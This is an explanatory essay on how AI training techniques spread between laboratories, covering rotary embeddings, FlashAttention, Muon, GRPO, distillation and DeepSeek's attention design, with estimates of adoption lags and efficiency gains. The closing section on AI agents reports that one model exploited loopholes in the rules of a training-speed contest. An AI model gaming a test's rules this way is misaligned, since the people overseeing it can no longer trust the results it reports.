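Google used rotary embeddings in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from April 2022, and cited Su's paper. PaLM also ran attention and the feed-forward block in parallel, and Google cited EleutherAI's GPT-J for that arrangement. Google's team had therefore studied EleutherAI's work, but it could have learned of rotary embeddings directly from Su's paper.

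The link to Meta is clearer because Touvron, Lavril and colleagues noted in *LLaMA* (2023) where they had found each of their main changes to the Transformer. They credited rotary embeddings to "GPTNeo". According to EleutherAI's history of its first year, the GPT-Neo weights were released on 21 March 2021, two days before Su's post, after months in storage, so Touvron and colleagues can't have meant the models themselves. They probably meant the GPT-Neo code, to which EleutherAI later added the method, or the similarly named GPT-NeoX. Without their note, a historian might have guessed that the technique came from PaLM. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) mentions only PaLM when describing LLaMA's use of it.

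Meta seems to have taken the idea without copying GPT-NeoX's code. *Unveiling the RoPE Implementations of Llama and DeepSeek* describes two ways to pair the numbers in a vector. GPT-J follows Su and pairs neighbouring numbers, whereas GPT-NeoX pairs each number in the first half with one in the second half. Both work, but a model trained with one gives wrong answers under the other unless someone reorders its weights. Meta's own code for LLaMA pairs neighbours and rotates the whole vector instead of a quarter of it.

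After LLaMA, rotary embeddings often spread together with other parts of its design. *TinyLlama* (2024) followed that design, adopting rotary embeddings along with SwiGLU and a type of normalisation. Engineers are still improving the code for rotary embeddings. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) rearranged the arithmetic to run faster on specialised AI chips while giving the same results.

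Su later joined Moonshot, but Google and Meta were using the technique without hiring him. The best explanation for how it reached them is a public write-up that EleutherAI translated, tested and turned into code for the frameworks other people used.

### FlashAttention

For a text of N tokens, ordinary attention computes N² scores. The GPU writes them to its main memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights, and reads those back to combine the tokens' values. Moving these numbers takes most of the time. According to *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the main memory of NVIDIA's A100 can move up to 2 terabytes a second, and the small memories beside its processors can move about 19, but each of those holds only 192 KB.

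FlashAttention works on blocks of tokens that fit in the small memories and never stores the full table of scores. The difficulty is that each weight depends on all the scores. A score s gets the weight eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all tokens, and the program doesn't know that sum until it reaches the last block. It solves this with a running total. Suppose three tokens have eˢ equal to 1, 3 and 4, and their values are 10, 20 and 30. Computed all at once, the answer is

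(1·10 + 3·20 + 4·30) / 8 = 23.75

If the first block contains two tokens, the program gets a total of 4 and an average of 17.5. When the third token arrives, the program combines the results as (4·17.5 + 4·30)/8, which is again 23.75. During training, it also recomputes scores when it needs them for the gradients, because this is faster than fetching them from main memory.

In a test on a medium-sized GPT-2, FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than ordinary attention, but it moved 4.4 GB of data instead of 40.3 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. Its output is the same as ordinary attention's apart from rounding, so adopters don't have to test whether it makes a large model worse. Earlier methods approximated attention to save arithmetic, but many of them saved no time in practice, and few people used them.

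FlashAttention would have been hard to use from a paper alone, because PyTorch gave researchers no fine control over where a GPU kept its data, so someone had to write a GPU program. Dao and colleagues released theirs, and within six months they had listed many of its users in *FlashAttention adoption*, including Megatron-LM, GPT-NeoX, DeepSpeed's inference engine and NVIDIA's FasterTransformer. The list also includes PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter medical model from Stanford, whose total training time FlashAttention nearly halved. Dao and colleagues had an interest in making the list long, but anyone can check most of the entries because they link to public code.

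Some groups wrote their own versions. Phil Tillet of OpenAI wrote one in Triton, a language for GPU programs, and other programmers wrote versions for JAX and Apple's chips. They could consult the original code as well as the paper, so these are not examples of a technique spreading through a paper alone. Tillet's version shows that someone at OpenAI understood the technique in 2022, but it doesn't show that OpenAI used it to train its main models.

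LLaMA came out nine months after the FlashAttention paper. Touvron and colleagues took their attention code from xFormers, a Meta library that used FlashAttention's method for computing gradients. They traced the rest of the idea to a 2021 paper by Rabe and Staats, who had also found a way to avoid storing all the attention scores. This case is therefore partly one of multiple discovery.

PyTorch 2.0, released on 15 March 2023, included a new attention function (PyTorch, 2023). PyTorch's *Out of the box acceleration and memory savings of 🤗 decoder models* explains that the function used FlashAttention's GPU code for both training and inference. PyTorch's developers pointed out that users previously had to find and install such software separately. With the new function, PyTorch chose the fastest available version for them. Dao published FlashAttention-2 in July 2023, and PyTorch (2024) added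 it in version 2.2 in January 2024, which made the attention function about twice as fast. Researchers who already used the function could get this speedup by upgrading PyTorch, even if they had not heard of FlashAttention-2.

FlashAttention is the strongest example of a technique spreading through code. NVIDIA's and EleutherAI's libraries included it within months of its release, and neither organisation had to hire Tri Dao, its lead author, to get it.

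### Muon

Muon also started with shared code. According to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), Keller Jordan and others developed it as a branch of nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's training program. The speed contest gave every entrant the same task and starting point, so outsiders could compare Muon with the previous record. Jordan and colleagues report that Muon cut the record for a small image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on an A100 GPU.

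Su, the inventor of rotary embeddings, was an early reader of Jordan's web page and wrote about Muon on his blog in late 2024. By February 2025 he was a co-author of Moonshot's paper on scaling Muon up, and he later wrote about why the company chose it. Moonshot had not hired any of Muon's inventors, but it therefore had someone who could judge an unfamiliar optimizer from its mathematics, which makes public code more useful to a laboratory.

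Jordan, Muon's inventor, went to OpenAI, but the first large models known to use Muon came from Moonshot, which suggests that it didn't spread only through his move. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains its best models, so it may have adopted Muon earlier than Moonshot or never adopted it. That makes it hard to rule out that Jordan brought the technique to OpenAI.

Early adopters of Muon could start from Jordan's code and from the fixes and distributed version that Moonshot had published in February 2025, so they did not have to wait for the main libraries. The Chinese company Zhipu used Muon for GLM-4.5 in July, about three months before PyTorch included it.

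Moonshot's demonstration of Muon may have mattered as much as its code. In April 2025, *Dion*, which proposed a rival optimizer, calculated that Muon's extra computation would become a bottleneck in a model with 405 billion parameters. Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, released three months later, showed other laboratories that Muon could work in a very large model, though it didn't refute the calculation because K2's matrices are mostly small. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* later reported that Muon matched or beat AdamW in mixtures of experts with 30 and 72 billion parameters, and that its results kept improving with larger batches while AdamW's did not.

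Muon has spread more easily among groups that train from scratch. *MuonAll* (2025) describes Moonshot's finding that Muon did no better than AdamW when researchers fine-tuned an existing public model, so groups that only adapt other people's models have less reason to switch. Theory has also lagged behind use. In September 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) was still investigating whether a well-known account of training with large steps applied to Muon.

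### GRPO and the training of reasoning models

After pre-training, developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning, using a program or another model to score its answers. For years the standard method was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). It needs a second network, the value model, to predict the score so that training can reward answers that beat the prediction. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the value model is hard to train because usually only the last token of an answer receives a score.

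In February 2024, DeepSeek's researchers introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It does without the value model by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them with one another. Answer i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of four answers is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct answer gets only 0.58, so a correct answer counts for more on a hard question. If all four are correct or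 all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

Besides the model in training, PPO keeps a reference copy and a value model in memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO removes the value model but usually needs more answers to each question. GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on a test of school mathematics and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a harder test.

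DeepSeek released that model's weights but not its GRPO training code. Alibaba's Qwen team used GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, before Hugging Face added it to TRL, its library for this kind of training, in January 2025. Alibaba's engineers probably worked from the paper, although outsiders can't rule out private contact with DeepSeek. Working from the paper is plausible because a group that already had PPO code could implement GRPO by deleting the value model and changing how it calculated the advantage.

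GRPO became popular only after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek had first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pre-trained model with simple rules for scoring answers. R1-Zero's score on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Within weeks, Meta's researchers had used GRPO in SWE-RL, which trained a model to fix software by comparing its changes with the real fixes. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives the model's score as 41.0% on a standard test of real software faults. A year after R1's release, *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on a Go-playing language model, described GRPO as widely used.

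TRL added GRPO in the same month that R1 came out, so the dates don't show how much the library, DeepSeek's report and the publicity each contributed to its spread. The algorithm itself may not have been the most important part. Days after R1's release, researchers at Berkeley reproduced some of its behaviour in small models on a number puzzle and reported that PPO worked as well as GRPO. The main thing that spread was the recipe of starting with a good pre-trained model, giving it problems with checkable answers, and letting it write at length before answering.

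OpenAI had already shown that something like this was possible when it announced o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason step by step, and showed that results improved with more training and more time to reason. It published a few examples of o1's reasoning but hid the full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. It also withheld the algorithm, the data and the model's size.

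DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1. Moonshot published a report on its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on almost the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Moonshot used a different algorithm from DeepSeek's, but neither had a value model. DeepSeek can't have learned GRPO from o1, because it published the method seven months before o1 came out. But o1 gave both companies good reason to use computing power on an approach that might otherwise have looked like a gamble. Collins's laser builders needed help from someone who had built a laser, but DeepSeek and Moonshot succeeded with no known help from OpenAI's staff.

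### Training on another model's answers

Reasoning skill can also spread through distillation, training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek generated about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning, and used them to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the competition problems, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning to the same model.

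In early 2025, researchers led by a Stanford group trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and the resulting model was competitive with an early version of o1 on some mathematics tests. At the time, Google displayed its model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid, but it didn't publish the evidence. Bloomberg reported that in late 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. DeepSeek later said in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the pre-training data, but acknowledged that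 the web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

If OpenAI is right that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs, those outputs may have improved the model DeepSeek started from. But they are a poor explanation for R1-Zero's progress during reinforcement learning, when the model learned from its own answers. DeepSeek also could not have copied o1's full reasoning through the normal interface, because OpenAI did not show it.

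In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It said it had identified the companies through IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of the requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which would be unusual for an ordinary customer to do thousands of times. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders have not seen the records.

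DeepSeek's alleged total of exchanges is almost a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, so it could have had a real effect on a particular skill. None of these exchanges would have revealed how Anthropic trained Claude.

### DeepSeek's attention and experts

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its V2 model in May 2024. Like PagedAttention, it addresses the size of the key-value cache, but it changes the model instead of the serving software. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, and each would normally need a key and a value of 128 numbers. That makes

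2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

numbers per token in every layer. Latent attention compresses them into one vector c of 512 numbers and stores that. A matrix U can rebuild a head's key as Uc when the model needs it. The software can even skip the rebuilding, because a query q gives the same score either way:

qᵀ(Uc) = (Uᵀq)ᵀc

Rotary embeddings prevent this shortcut because they put a position-dependent rotation between q and U. DeepSeek solved this by storing another 64 numbers per token, shared by all the heads, to encode the position. The cache then holds 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of 32,768, a 57-fold reduction.

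DeepSeek had also changed the mixture of experts, in a paper from January 2024. It used many small experts where others had used a few large ones, and it added shared experts that process every token. A router that picks 2 of 16 experts has 120 possible combinations. Cutting each expert into four and picking 8 of 64 takes about the same computation but allows more than 4.4 billion combinations, so the experts can specialise more.

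Moonshot adopted both designs. It based Moonlight, from February 2025, on a small version of DeepSeek-V3, and Kimi K2 followed V3 closely. The files Moonshot released with K2 are unusually direct evidence of this. The configuration file gives the model's architecture as "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM", the name of DeepSeek's class in the Transformers format. Moonshot also told users whose software didn't recognise K2 that they could relabel it as a DeepSeek-V3 model.

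Moonshot reused the design of DeepSeek's V3 and the code that defines it, but trained K2 from scratch rather than using DeepSeek's trained weights. After its own experiments, Moonshot increased the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. According to Moonshot's report on K2, keeping 128 heads would have added 83% to the computation needed for very long texts and reduced error only slightly.

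DeepSeek published much of its supporting software over five days in late February 2025. The releases included FlashMLA for running latent attention quickly on GPUs, DeepEP for communication between experts, and DeepGEMM for multiplying matrices in 8-bit arithmetic. Moonlight came out at almost the same time, so its developers must have trained it without these releases, though they had DeepSeek's technical reports and the model definitions published with its weights. The later software probably made the design cheaper for other companies to run. Mistral's Large 3, from December 2025, also has a design close to V3's, and vLLM first supported it by extending its DeepSeek code.

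Luo Fuli, who co-wrote the DeepSeek-V2 paper, later joined Xiaomi to work on its MiMo models. MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, nevertheless uses sliding windows and shared keys instead of that paper's latent attention. This is only one case, and Luo may have brought a great deal of other know-how. Latent attention did reach Moonshot and Mistral, though neither is publicly known to have hired anyone from DeepSeek. DeepSeek has adopted outside work too, as DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon, which was developed elsewhere.

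### Why these cases favour public channels

These five techniques are a biased sample because all are famous successes that their inventors described in public. A technique that a company kept secret could not have become a well-documented case, however many laboratories learned it from recruits. Suppose 100 techniques spread through public code and another 100 through private hiring, and outsiders can trace 90 of the first group but only 10 of the second. Code would then account for 90% of the traceable cases, although both channels carried the same number of techniques.

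Private hiring leaves few traces because neither employer wants to document it, while code has dates, names and a history of changes, and a company that reuses it may have to keep a copyright notice. Even when a technique can be traced through code, new hires may have given help that no report mentions, such as advice on which settings to try first.

The channels also overlap. EleutherAI needed Su's explanation before it could write its code, and Moonshot needed skilled readers as well as Jordan's repository. The last column of the table therefore gives the channel with the best evidence, though others may also have mattered.

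| Technique | First disclosure | Public code | Use by other groups | Best-supported channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings | March 2021 | March 2021; EleutherAI's versions by April | GPT-J, June 2021; PaLM, April 2022; LLaMA, February 2023 | Public write-ups, helped by EleutherAI's code and tests |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Released with the paper; PyTorch 2.0, March 2023 | Megatron-LM and GPT-NeoX software, 2022; LLaMA, February 2023 | Code |
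| Muon | October 2024 | October 2024; PyTorch, October 2025 | Moonlight, February 2025; Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, July 2025 | Code and a web page, then Moonshot's report |
| GRPO | February 2024 | TRL, January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024; SWE-RL, February 2025 | Paper at first; reports and code after R1 |
| DeepSeek's experts and latent attention | January and May 2024 | Model definitions released with the weights; faster GPU code, February 2025 | Moonlight, February 2025; Kimi K2, July 2025; Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Technical reports and model definitions |

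## How much time do shared code and mobile researchers save?

Zhipu released GLM-4.5, which it trained with Muon, nine months after Jordan's group put the optimizer online. Nobody knows how long Zhipu would have needed without public code, because nobody can observe the same technique spreading both with the code and without it. A hypothetical example can still show what the answer depends on.

### A 24-month example

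The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a laboratory that relies on papers takes 24 months to get a new technique into a released model, and that shared code and an experienced recruit cut the first two stages of the adoption lag from nine months to two. The last column adds the more optimistic assumption that the recruit also halves testing time.

| Stage | Papers only | With code and a recruit | With faster testing too |
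|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing of the technique | 3 months | 1 | 1 |
| Implementing it | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing it at scale | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Training a model | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Releasing the model | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 17 | 14 |

Hearing and implementing now go 4.5 times as fast, but the whole lag falls by only 29%. In general, if the faster stages made up a fraction f of the original lag L, and they now go s times as fast, the new lag is

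L × (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is 9/24, or 0.375, and s is 4.5, which gives 24 × (0.625 + 0.083) = 17 months. A larger s shrinks only the last term, so even if hearing and implementing took no time, 15 months would remain. Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, for a program in which only some parts can run faster.

The saving is much larger for a technique that needs no new training run. A laboratory might take three months to hear of a technique like PagedAttention, six to implement it and one to test it. If shared code and mobile researchers cut the first two stages to two months combined, the total falls from ten months to three, or by 70%.

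The formula assumes that training starts as soon as testing ends, but large runs start when the computers are free. In the example, the laboratory is ready to train after 15 months without help and after 8 months with it. If its big runs start in months 12 and 24, the help saves a year. If they start in months 4 and 16, the help saves nothing, because the laboratory has to wait until month 16 either way.

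### Can a recruit shorten testing?

No study has measured whether experienced recruits shorten testing at scale. They could save a lot of time, because small experiments are a poor guide to what works in a large model. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI (a research organisation that tracks trends in AI), University of Chicago researchers reviewed past advances. They found that the largest ones had needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

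Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much the benefit of one such advance, the Transformer, depends on scale. They compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that the ratio would have been about 77 at the largest computing budgets of 2017. A laboratory that had tested both designs only in tiny models would therefore have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at larger scales.

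Small tests can also make a technique look better than it is. HybridNorm looked good at 1.2 billion parameters but broke down at 3 billion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

A recruit who has seen a technique succeed or fail in a very large model already knows the result of a test that her new employer would otherwise pay for. She can advise her colleagues on which ideas to try first and roughly where problems will arise. The employer still has to run some tests of its own because its data, software and model differ from those she worked with. Halving the time seems plausible if she has used the technique at full scale, but optimistic otherwise.

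A public report can do part of the same job, as Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 did for Muon.

### Grouped-query attention and mixtures of experts

Two techniques from Google took very different amounts of time to spread. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues introduced grouped-query attention in *GQA* (May 2023) as a compromise between ordinary attention and Shazeer's multi-query attention. It divides the heads into groups and gives each group its own set of keys and values, whereas multi-query attention shares one set among all the heads.

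The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers and 64 heads, with keys of 8,192 numbers in total per layer. With ordinary attention its cache would need

2 × 8,192 × 80 × 2 bytes = 2,621,440 bytes

or about 2.6 MB for every token. With the heads in eight groups, it needs an eighth of that.

Ainslie and colleagues tested the method on a large version of T5, Google's text model. Ordinary attention took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average across seven tasks. Multi-query attention took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. With eight groups, the model took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1, nearly matching the quality of ordinary attention and the speed of multi-query attention. The researchers converted a finished model rather than training one from scratch. They averaged its key and value matrices within each group, then continued training for 5% of the original number of steps.

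Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, two months after the paper on grouped-query attention, and used the technique in its 34- and 70-billion-parameter versions. *Llama 2* (2023) gives memory as the reason. Meta had doubled the length of text the model could handle, which made the cache of keys and values larger. Multi-query attention would have saved even more memory, but it is awkward when eight GPUs share a model, because each GPU needs a copy of the single set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention with eight groups gives each GPU its own set.

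The two-month lag is suspiciously short. Meta's model card dates Llama 2's training to between January and July 2023, so Meta's engineers may well have been working on the idea before the paper appeared. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge that Markus Rabe had independently developed the same method and put code online. The lag also depends on the starting date. It was 44 months if counted from November 2019, when Shazeer published multi-query attention, which contains most of the idea.

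Mixtures of experts took much longer to spread. The idea dates from 1991, according to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022). Shazeer was also the first author of *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the version that language models use. It has up to thousands of experts, but only a few of them process each example. Google's PaLM was still a dense model in 2022, which means that it used all its parameters for every token. Mistral released Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts for each token, in December 2023. Meta's Llama 3 was still dense in July 2024, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta adopted mixtures of experts only with Llama 4 in April 2025, more than eight years after the 2017 paper.

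The channel can't explain this difference, because Google published both techniques and Meta could read about both. PaLM is even better evidence. Google had employed the inventors and had trained several mixtures of experts by 2022, so it already knew the technique and had little left to implement, but it still chose a dense model for its largest run.

Engineering difficulty and need explain more about when labs adopt a technique than shared code and mobile researchers do. Grouped-query attention changes a few matrices and saves memory immediately. It became more valuable as companies began to serve models to millions of people and process longer texts. A mixture of experts saves computation but needs memory for all its experts, and its GPUs must constantly send tokens to one another. Training can also go wrong if the router sends too many tokens to a few experts. Meta chose a dense design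 for Llama 3 partly to keep training stable. Based on other people's studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that mixtures of experts cut computation by about half. That saving is worth a lot of engineering when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less when it costs one million.

Better software, including shared code such as the routines in Megatron Core, also made mixtures of experts more efficient over those years. Two techniques are too few to separate these causes. But in both cases, getting hold of the idea seems to have taken a laboratory only a small part of the lag.

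### When libraries slow an idea down

Shared code can also slow the adoption of ideas it wasn't built for. In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) described their trouble with capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. The basic operations of capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips. Library developers had focused on hand-tuning a small number of kernels, and none of them performed the operations that capsule networks needed.

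Barham and Isard could have a compiler generate a new kernel, but the results were unreliable. After an hour's search, the code generated for an ordinary image operation was still eight times slower than the best version. In another case, a search of about 17 minutes found a kernel that beat a hand-tuned one, but a model needs many kernels. It was easiest and fastest to build capsules out of operations PyTorch and TensorFlow already had, although this moved about a hundred times more data than necessary.

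Hooker (2020) named the wider problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but processors were poor at multiplying large matrices, and the popular AI languages, Lisp and Prolog, suited logical rules. Progress came when researchers began using GPUs, originally designed for graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

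Hardware was probably not the only cause of that delay, since large collections of images and text were also scarce before the internet. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. Capsule networks, for example, might have given disappointing results even with perfectly optimized kernels.

Muon is a clearer case, because it did turn out to work. ZeRO and FSDP had reduced the memory AdamW uses on each GPU by splitting up matrices that Muon needs whole, and DeepSpeed's users waited about 17 months for Muon to work with ZeRO's third stage. This kind of incompatibility lengthens implementation. It can also make testing misleading, because a laboratory may reject a good idea after trying a slow version of it. Tables of adoption lags leave out ideas rejected this way.

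*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress by directing effort towards methods that researchers can use immediately. The Transformer improved quickly because thousands of people were working on the same few kernels.

Newer tools make it easier to try methods that standard libraries don't already support. Triton lets a researcher write a GPU kernel in a language close to Python, and PyTorch's FlexAttention, from 2024, turns a few lines describing a new kind of attention into fast GPU code. Both resemble remedies that Hooker proposed. They haven't solved the problem, since Thinking Machines and Colfax Research still had to write a special kernel for Inkling's attention in 2026.

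### How fast do methods improve?

The value of saving a few months depends on how quickly the field's methods improve. Researchers usually measure this as the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a result that took 300 GPUs last year takes 100 this year, efficiency has improved threefold.

Anson Ho reviewed the main estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. A widely cited 2024 study, which Ho led, found a threefold improvement each year between 2012 and 2023. Ho's best guess for current training is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Estimates vary so much because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use and because benchmarks go out of date.

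The 2024 study implied a 22,000-fold gain over 11 years. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain from individual techniques and could account for 3,360-fold at the scale of leading models. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7. All the other techniques they counted contributed a combined factor of only about 2.6. These factors are rough because the researchers had to extrapolate from very small models, by about five orders of magnitude according to Ho.

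Data may matter more than shared code or mobile researchers. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 experiment that combined public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. In small models, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, while better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The gain from better data could be smaller in large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text.

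Other studies cover different kinds of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates efficiency in running finished models, using the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Aaron Scher measured how fast later developers catch up, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies risks from advanced AI.)

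| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known techniques at leading scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Data and design in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
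| Ho's 2026 best guess | All training, including after pre-training | 10× |

These figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged. They also don't isolate the effect of diffusion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so much of the progress may come from having more staff.

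### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier, which means reaching a new capability, from catching up, which means matching someone else's capability with less computation than they used. Followers have several advantages: they know that the goal is possible, they can train on the leader's outputs, and they may have read about its methods.

Faster copying helps followers but doesn't improve the leader's own model. Suppose the leader's methods improve threefold a year and a follower always uses methods that are 24 months old. The follower needs 9 times (3²) as much computation to match the leader. If shared code and recruits reduce the delay to 17 months, it needs only about 4.7 times as much. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, the same reduction in delay lowers the computation needed from 100 times the leader's to 26 times.

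Scher's estimate of catch-up is less certain than its headline figure implies. He measured the rate separately at a dozen levels of capability and got results from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* objected that some of the first models to reach a given level had used computation inefficiently, which makes the progress since then look larger than it was. When Scher reran the analysis without two of the suspect models, the main estimate fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers targeted the benchmarks.

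Small laboratories benefit less from copying a technique whose gains depend on scale. A laboratory that could afford only small training runs would have gained far less from the Transformer than Google did, even with the same paper and code.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 models to separate the effects of computation, shared methods and company-specific advantages. Between the first and last periods studied, a little over a year and a half apart, shared progress improved models as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computation would have. But among the best models, computation accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Below the frontier, shared methods and company-specific advantages mattered much more, and the two contributed about equally.

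If that is right, faster copying mostly helps companies make small, cheap models and does little to advance the frontier. But the study may understate the role of methods at the frontier, for two reasons. First, the best early model in its data is a version of Llama, although OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in the same period, so the data miss part of the frontier. Second, the regression attributes to computation gains that depended on software. Without techniques like tensor parallelism and ZeRO, a laboratory could not have used thousands of GPUs to train one model.

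Copying can also advance the frontier directly if laboratories build on one another's discoveries. Suppose each new idea takes a year of research and comes from a different laboratory, which must first hear of the previous idea and get it working. Cutting the time for those two stages from nine months to two would shorten the interval between ideas from 21 months to 14, making progress 50% faster. This effect is larger than the 29% saving in the full lag because nobody has to wait for a model's release. Muon's history looks somewhat like this sequence, since Moonshot improved on Jordan's optimizer and DeepSeek later used it. The effect would be much smaller if each laboratory would soon have found the next idea alone.

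### The case for keeping methods secret

A company that expects rivals to copy its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied a version of this argument to national security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year, so two years of progress are worth about as much as a tenfold increase in computing power. A rival government could get that advantage by stealing a few documents or recruiting the right person. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted American laboratories to guard their methods far more strictly.

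*From AGI to ASI* (2026) measures progress in effective compute, which multiplies hardware and software gains together. It assumes yearly factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, for a total of 11.25. On those numbers, a rival that stole every algorithm but couldn't buy more or better chips would still fall behind by a factor of 3.75 a year.

Secrecy also slows down laboratories in the same country, because they can't build on each other's work. American evidence on non-competes suggests that restricting staff movement reduced innovation overall, even though it gave companies more reason to invest. That evidence comes from patents in many industries, and the net effect could differ for a handful of AI companies with enormous research budgets. A head start of a few months may be enough to justify their investment, since they can sell the better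 model in the meantime.

If leading companies do keep more to themselves, followers will catch up more slowly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that small developers would still close the gap in the long run, as long as some progress is still shared.

### AI agents in the laboratories

AI agents now do a growing part of the work that shared code and recruits used to save. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Anthropic's Claude Fable brought new ideas to a contest to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible, whereas two earlier models had mostly adjusted the length of training. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable also improved the low-level GPU code and was good at exploiting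 loopholes in the rules, so people have to check such results carefully.

In the 24-month example, an agent that implemented the technique in a day would save a month on top of what shared code and the recruit had already saved. It could also shorten the six months of testing, but not the time spent waiting for GPUs. If that wait takes four months, and writing code and studying results takes the other two, testing would still take at least four months.

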